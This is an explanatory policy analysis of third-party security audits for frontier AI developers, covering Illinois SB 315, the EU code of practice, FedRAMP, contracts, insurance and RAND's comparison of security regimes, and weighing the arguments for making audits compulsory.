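Illinois enacted an audit requirement in SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026. From January 1, 2028, large frontier developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's section on frameworks. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies affected. A second Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, also proposed audits of large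 developers.

Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version of SB 315 that the state Senate passed, sets out how the audit would work. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The report has to:

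- judge whether the developer substantially complied, and explain any material deviations
- assess its internal controls in detail
- name the people who did the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest
- describe the methods and the kind of information reviewed

An ISO certificate contains almost none of this. The last two items would also help a reader spot an auditor who signed without testing. A strict ban on notes could undo some of the benefit, because an auditor working from memory will struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

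The main weakness is that the companies have to confirm compliance "with their own standards", as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) puts it. SOC 2 has the same problem. If Larkfield's framework promises protection against criminal groups, the auditor can test that promise, but Calder Labs could pass with much weaker defenses if it promises only "appropriate safeguards".

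The Senate's text doesn't name SOC 2 or ISO as an acceptable audit. Larkfield could give its auditor both reports as evidence about access controls, but neither covers the rest of the framework, such as how Larkfield decides whether a model is dangerous. The text lets a developer comply through an equivalent federal rule if it includes comparable third-party audits, but not through a private standard.

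The developer has to publish a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The public and state officials also get a redacted copy of the report. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds no explicit right for any state body to see the unredacted report, though developers have to keep it for as long as they deploy a frontier model, plus five years. The attorney general might obtain it in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue, which might be in the redacted part.

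The penalties match New York's. A company that skipped its first audit would therefore be fined at most $1 million, about the price of a five-month audit like Calder's, so on financial grounds alone it might be unsure whether to pay for the audit or the fine. Skipping a second audit could bring a $3 million fine, and the bad publicity would probably matter more than either penalty.

Other governments are considering audits. DLA Piper describes a discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", that would have the federal government license and oversee the organizations that audit large developers. A new Virginia law requires a study of whether a similar system is feasible.

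### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

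The code comes closer than the state laws to requiring defenses that would stop a thief. Each signatory has to define a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to resist, including its own insiders and non-state outsiders. It then has to adopt a list of protections for the weights, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. A model is exempt if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

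The code has no general audit requirement, but signatories must have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models. There are exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that search for evaluators and find none. The evaluators mainly test what a model can do. The code separately provides for independent outside reviews to check that a company's defenses meet the security goal. A SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate could serve only as supporting evidence.

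The European Commission's AI Office receives the developer's framework, a report on each model, and available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers. The public may get only summaries. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, a power that the three state laws don't give their officials.

The European Commission can fine a company for breaking the AI Act, whereas a voluntary code carries no fines. Since August 2026, the maximum fine has been 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, that is $300 million, a hundred times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

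| Rule | Is an outside audit compulsory? | Would SOC 2 or ISO satisfy it? | Who sees the result? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | No audit to satisfy; the framework can cite them | The public sees the redacted framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | No | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Yes, every year | Not alone | The public and state officials see a redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million |
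| EU code and AI Act | Outside tests of models, with exceptions; no general security audit | Supporting evidence only | The AI Office; the public may see summaries | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
| FedRAMP | Yes, for cloud services that seek authorization | No | Federal agencies; the public sees the service's status | Loss of authorization |

### Selling to the US government

A government can also impose audits as a customer. FedRAMP, the US program for authorizing cloud services, requires more controls from NIST's security catalog for more sensitive uses. Its traditional route requires 323 controls at the moderate level and 410 at the high level. An accredited outside assessor tests the controls, and a federal agency reviews the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The provider then reports regularly on its weaknesses and is reassessed each year. A newer route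 called 20x relies more on automated evidence. As with SOC 2, the provider generally chooses and pays the assessor, but under FedRAMP the government sees the detailed results and can refuse authorization.

Google holds its own high-level authorization for Gemini in Workspace, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have reached agencies through cloud companies' authorizations, including Microsoft's for its Azure OpenAI service and Amazon's for Bedrock in its government cloud. An agency should check whose authorization it is relying on. Amazon's covers the machines on which Bedrock runs a copy of Claude, but not the clusters where Anthropic trained the model, from which a thief could take the same weights.

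Defense contracts can also include a standard clause requiring contractors to protect sensitive defense information on their own systems. Contractors long vouched for their own compliance, but in November 2025 the Pentagon began phasing in a program called CMMC, which requires many of them to get an outside assessment. Because the clause applies to the government's information, it would protect a military document that an officer uploads to Larkfield but not ordinarily the weights of Larkfield's commercial model.

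### Private contracts and insurance

A private buyer can write similar conditions into its contract. The hospital that plans to use Larkfield's models could require:

- a SOC 2 Type 2 report every year that names the product it buys, with no gap between periods
- notice within ten days if Larkfield receives a qualified opinion, loses a certificate or changes auditors
- proof of a successful retest for any exception that affects patient notes
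- the right to leave without a penalty if Larkfield fails to provide these

"Vendor shall maintain SOC 2 compliance" is a much weaker clause, because a report on any Larkfield product might satisfy it. The hospital should also read the limit on damages. If it pays $200,000 a year and the contract caps Larkfield's liability at one year's fees, it can recover at most 4% of its losses from a breach that costs it $5 million. The hospital is still in a better position under the contract than under the state laws, which leave enforcement of the framework duties to the attorney general.

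This approach depends on the customer's bargaining power. A government or a large bank may get its own clauses, while a clinic with five doctors has to accept Larkfield's standard terms. Customers also have little reason to bargain for protection of the model weights, because theft of the weights would mostly harm Larkfield and third parties.

Insurers might enforce good security because they want to limit their losses. Cyber insurers commonly ask applicants about multifactor login, backups and incident plans, and a company that answers falsely can lose its cover. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a client's policy, alleging that the client had misstated its use of multifactor login, and the client agreed to the cancellation. An insurer could also require an outside audit as a condition of cover. AIUC-1, the certification for AI agents, already has links to insurance.

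But an insurer has little financial reason to demand defenses against losses above its policy limit. The state laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An insurer that has sold Larkfield $50 million of cover would pay at most 5% of a $1 billion loss. Policies may also exclude attacks by nation-states, which RAND's highest security levels are meant to address.

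### RAND's comparison of security regimes

Other industries have had compulsory security rules for decades. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compares seven US regimes that cover chemical plants, the electric grid, nuclear reactors, classified information, defense contractors, health records and payment cards. It also draws on FedRAMP, which one of its tables lists as an eighth case.

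It finds four elements in every regime, and regimes with a badly developed element did worse at getting companies to comply. The examples of failure are instructive:

| Element | What it involves | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and capacity | Legal authority, money and expert staff | Investigators for the health privacy law HIPAA fell by 30% from 2010 to 2023 while complaints and breaches rose |
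| Security requirements | Clear standards for protecting data, systems and buildings | The government left its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants unrevised for more than a decade |
| Verification | Audits, inspections, reports or automated monitoring | Some scanners used for payment-card checks missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses got certificates |
| Enforcement | Penalties, lost privileges or public disclosure | The electric industry's own body lacked the power to compel utilities until Congress acted in 2005 |

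The electric grid is the best test of an industry agreement. After a blackout in 1965 left more than 30 million people without electricity, utilities created voluntary reliability standards, but some companies didn't fully follow them. Congress made such standards mandatory after the grid's largest blackout, in 2003. Payment cards are a more encouraging example, because the industry wrote its own rules and still enforces them. But card companies have leverage over shops that want to accept cards, and AI developers have no comparable leverage over one another.

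Judged by the same four elements, Illinois has made verification compulsory but has not specified the requirements. The state's emergency management agency would also need expert staff to evaluate the redacted reports it receives.

Mitch and colleagues then outline four approaches for AI. In the first, Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department that sets standards for all high-risk developers, inspects them and runs its own penetration tests. It could fine violators or suspend their operations. The second would extend FedRAMP to AI developers that want federal business. The third is an industry consortium that certifies its members after outside audits and publicly names those that fail to comply. The last is voluntary collaboration, in which the government helps write standards, shares intelligence about attackers, and offers developers penetration testing and background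 checks.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Voluntary collaboration | Low | Low | Light |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments. The researchers drew no firm conclusion about which regimes work best because they had little public data on how secure the regulated companies were. They interviewed 17 people, few of them current employees of AI developers. The "high" rating for government standards also depends on the regulator being well run, which the HIPAA and chemical-plant examples give some reason to doubt. The order of the ratings is still plausible, because companies can opt out of a consortium but not a law.

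The approaches can also be combined. Federal buyers could start with authorization while Congress debates a statute, and intelligence about attackers would be useful under any approach. The researchers say the choice depends on how dangerous frontier AI is likely to be. The heavy burden of the first approach may be justified for someone who expects stolen models to cause catastrophes, but probably not for someone who expects ordinary commercial losses.

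### Whether audits should be compulsory

The main argument for requiring audits is that a developer bears only part of the cost of a theft. Suppose a set of defenses costs a developer $60 million a year and cuts the annual chance of theft from 6% to 1%. If a theft would cost the developer $800 million, the defenses save it an average of $40 million a year, so it won't buy them. If the theft would also cost other people $8 billion, the defenses save those people an average of $400 million a year. Competition makes the problem worse, since a company that slows down to improve security may fall behind one that doesn't. A rule that binds both companies removes that disadvantage.

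Opponents reply that developers already have strong reasons to guard their most valuable property, and the money and expertise to do it. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge this and note that several leading companies have published security commitments. But the example already counts Larkfield's own loss, and it still falls short. A stronger objection is that the rule wouldn't bind foreign competitors, so the most advanced AI development could move abroad. That risk depends on how much the rule slows developers down, and an audit alone should slow them much less than having to do all their research on an isolated network.

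Opponents also warn of checkbox compliance. A company that is forced into an audit may look for the cheapest way to pass instead of trying to learn something, as a volunteer might. NetChoice (2026), a trade association that opposed the Illinois bill, predicted that its audits would become "theater" because auditors can't measure compliance with vague terms. Some of the wording it attacked, including a ban on "unreasonable catastrophic risk", isn't in the version the Senate passed, but what happened with payment-card certificates makes the worry reasonable. A law can reduce the problem by making the developer name the attackers it claims to resist and by requiring break-in tests that simulate them. It also needs to provide for checks on the auditors, or mandatory audits could enrich the lenient ones.

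NetChoice argues that audit costs burden startups more than large companies. Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold mostly addresses this concern, since a $1 million audit would cost a developer just above it about 0.2% of its revenue. But the threshold would also exempt a well-funded startup with almost no revenue, even if it had trained a model as capable as the leaders' and its weights were just as valuable to a thief. A threshold based on spending on computing power would cover that startup and still exempt small firms that build on other developers' models.

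The shortage of auditors is the most serious practical objection. NetChoice points out that there are no recognized standards, licenses or established methods for auditing frontier safety, and it wanted Illinois to study the question before requiring audits. Supporters can answer that firms won't train auditors until someone has to hire them, and that the law gave them almost 18 months. The number of auditors needed is also small. If twelve developers each needed eight people for five months, 40 full-time experts could do the work in a year, provided the audits didn't all fall in the same months. But it may be hard to find 40 people who can convincingly imitate a government's hackers and have no ties to the companies they audit. Illinois could reasonably accept narrower audits in 2028, as long as each report states what the auditors did not test.

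The last objection is that rules become outdated. California's and New York's thresholds rest on a fixed amount of computing power, and a developer with better methods may soon build a dangerous model with less. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend new definitions every year, but the legislature would still have to adopt them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should let agencies set standards and hold companies to them. That is faster than passing a new statute each time, but the agency responsible for chemical plants did not revise its guidance for a decade, although it could have. A law could instead force reviews by giving each standard an expiry date, but a standard might then lapse without a replacement. The chemical-plant program's legal authority expired in 2023, and the government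 can no longer enforce its rules. It would be safer to keep the old standard in force until a new one replaces it, and to require the agency to explain every missed review in public.
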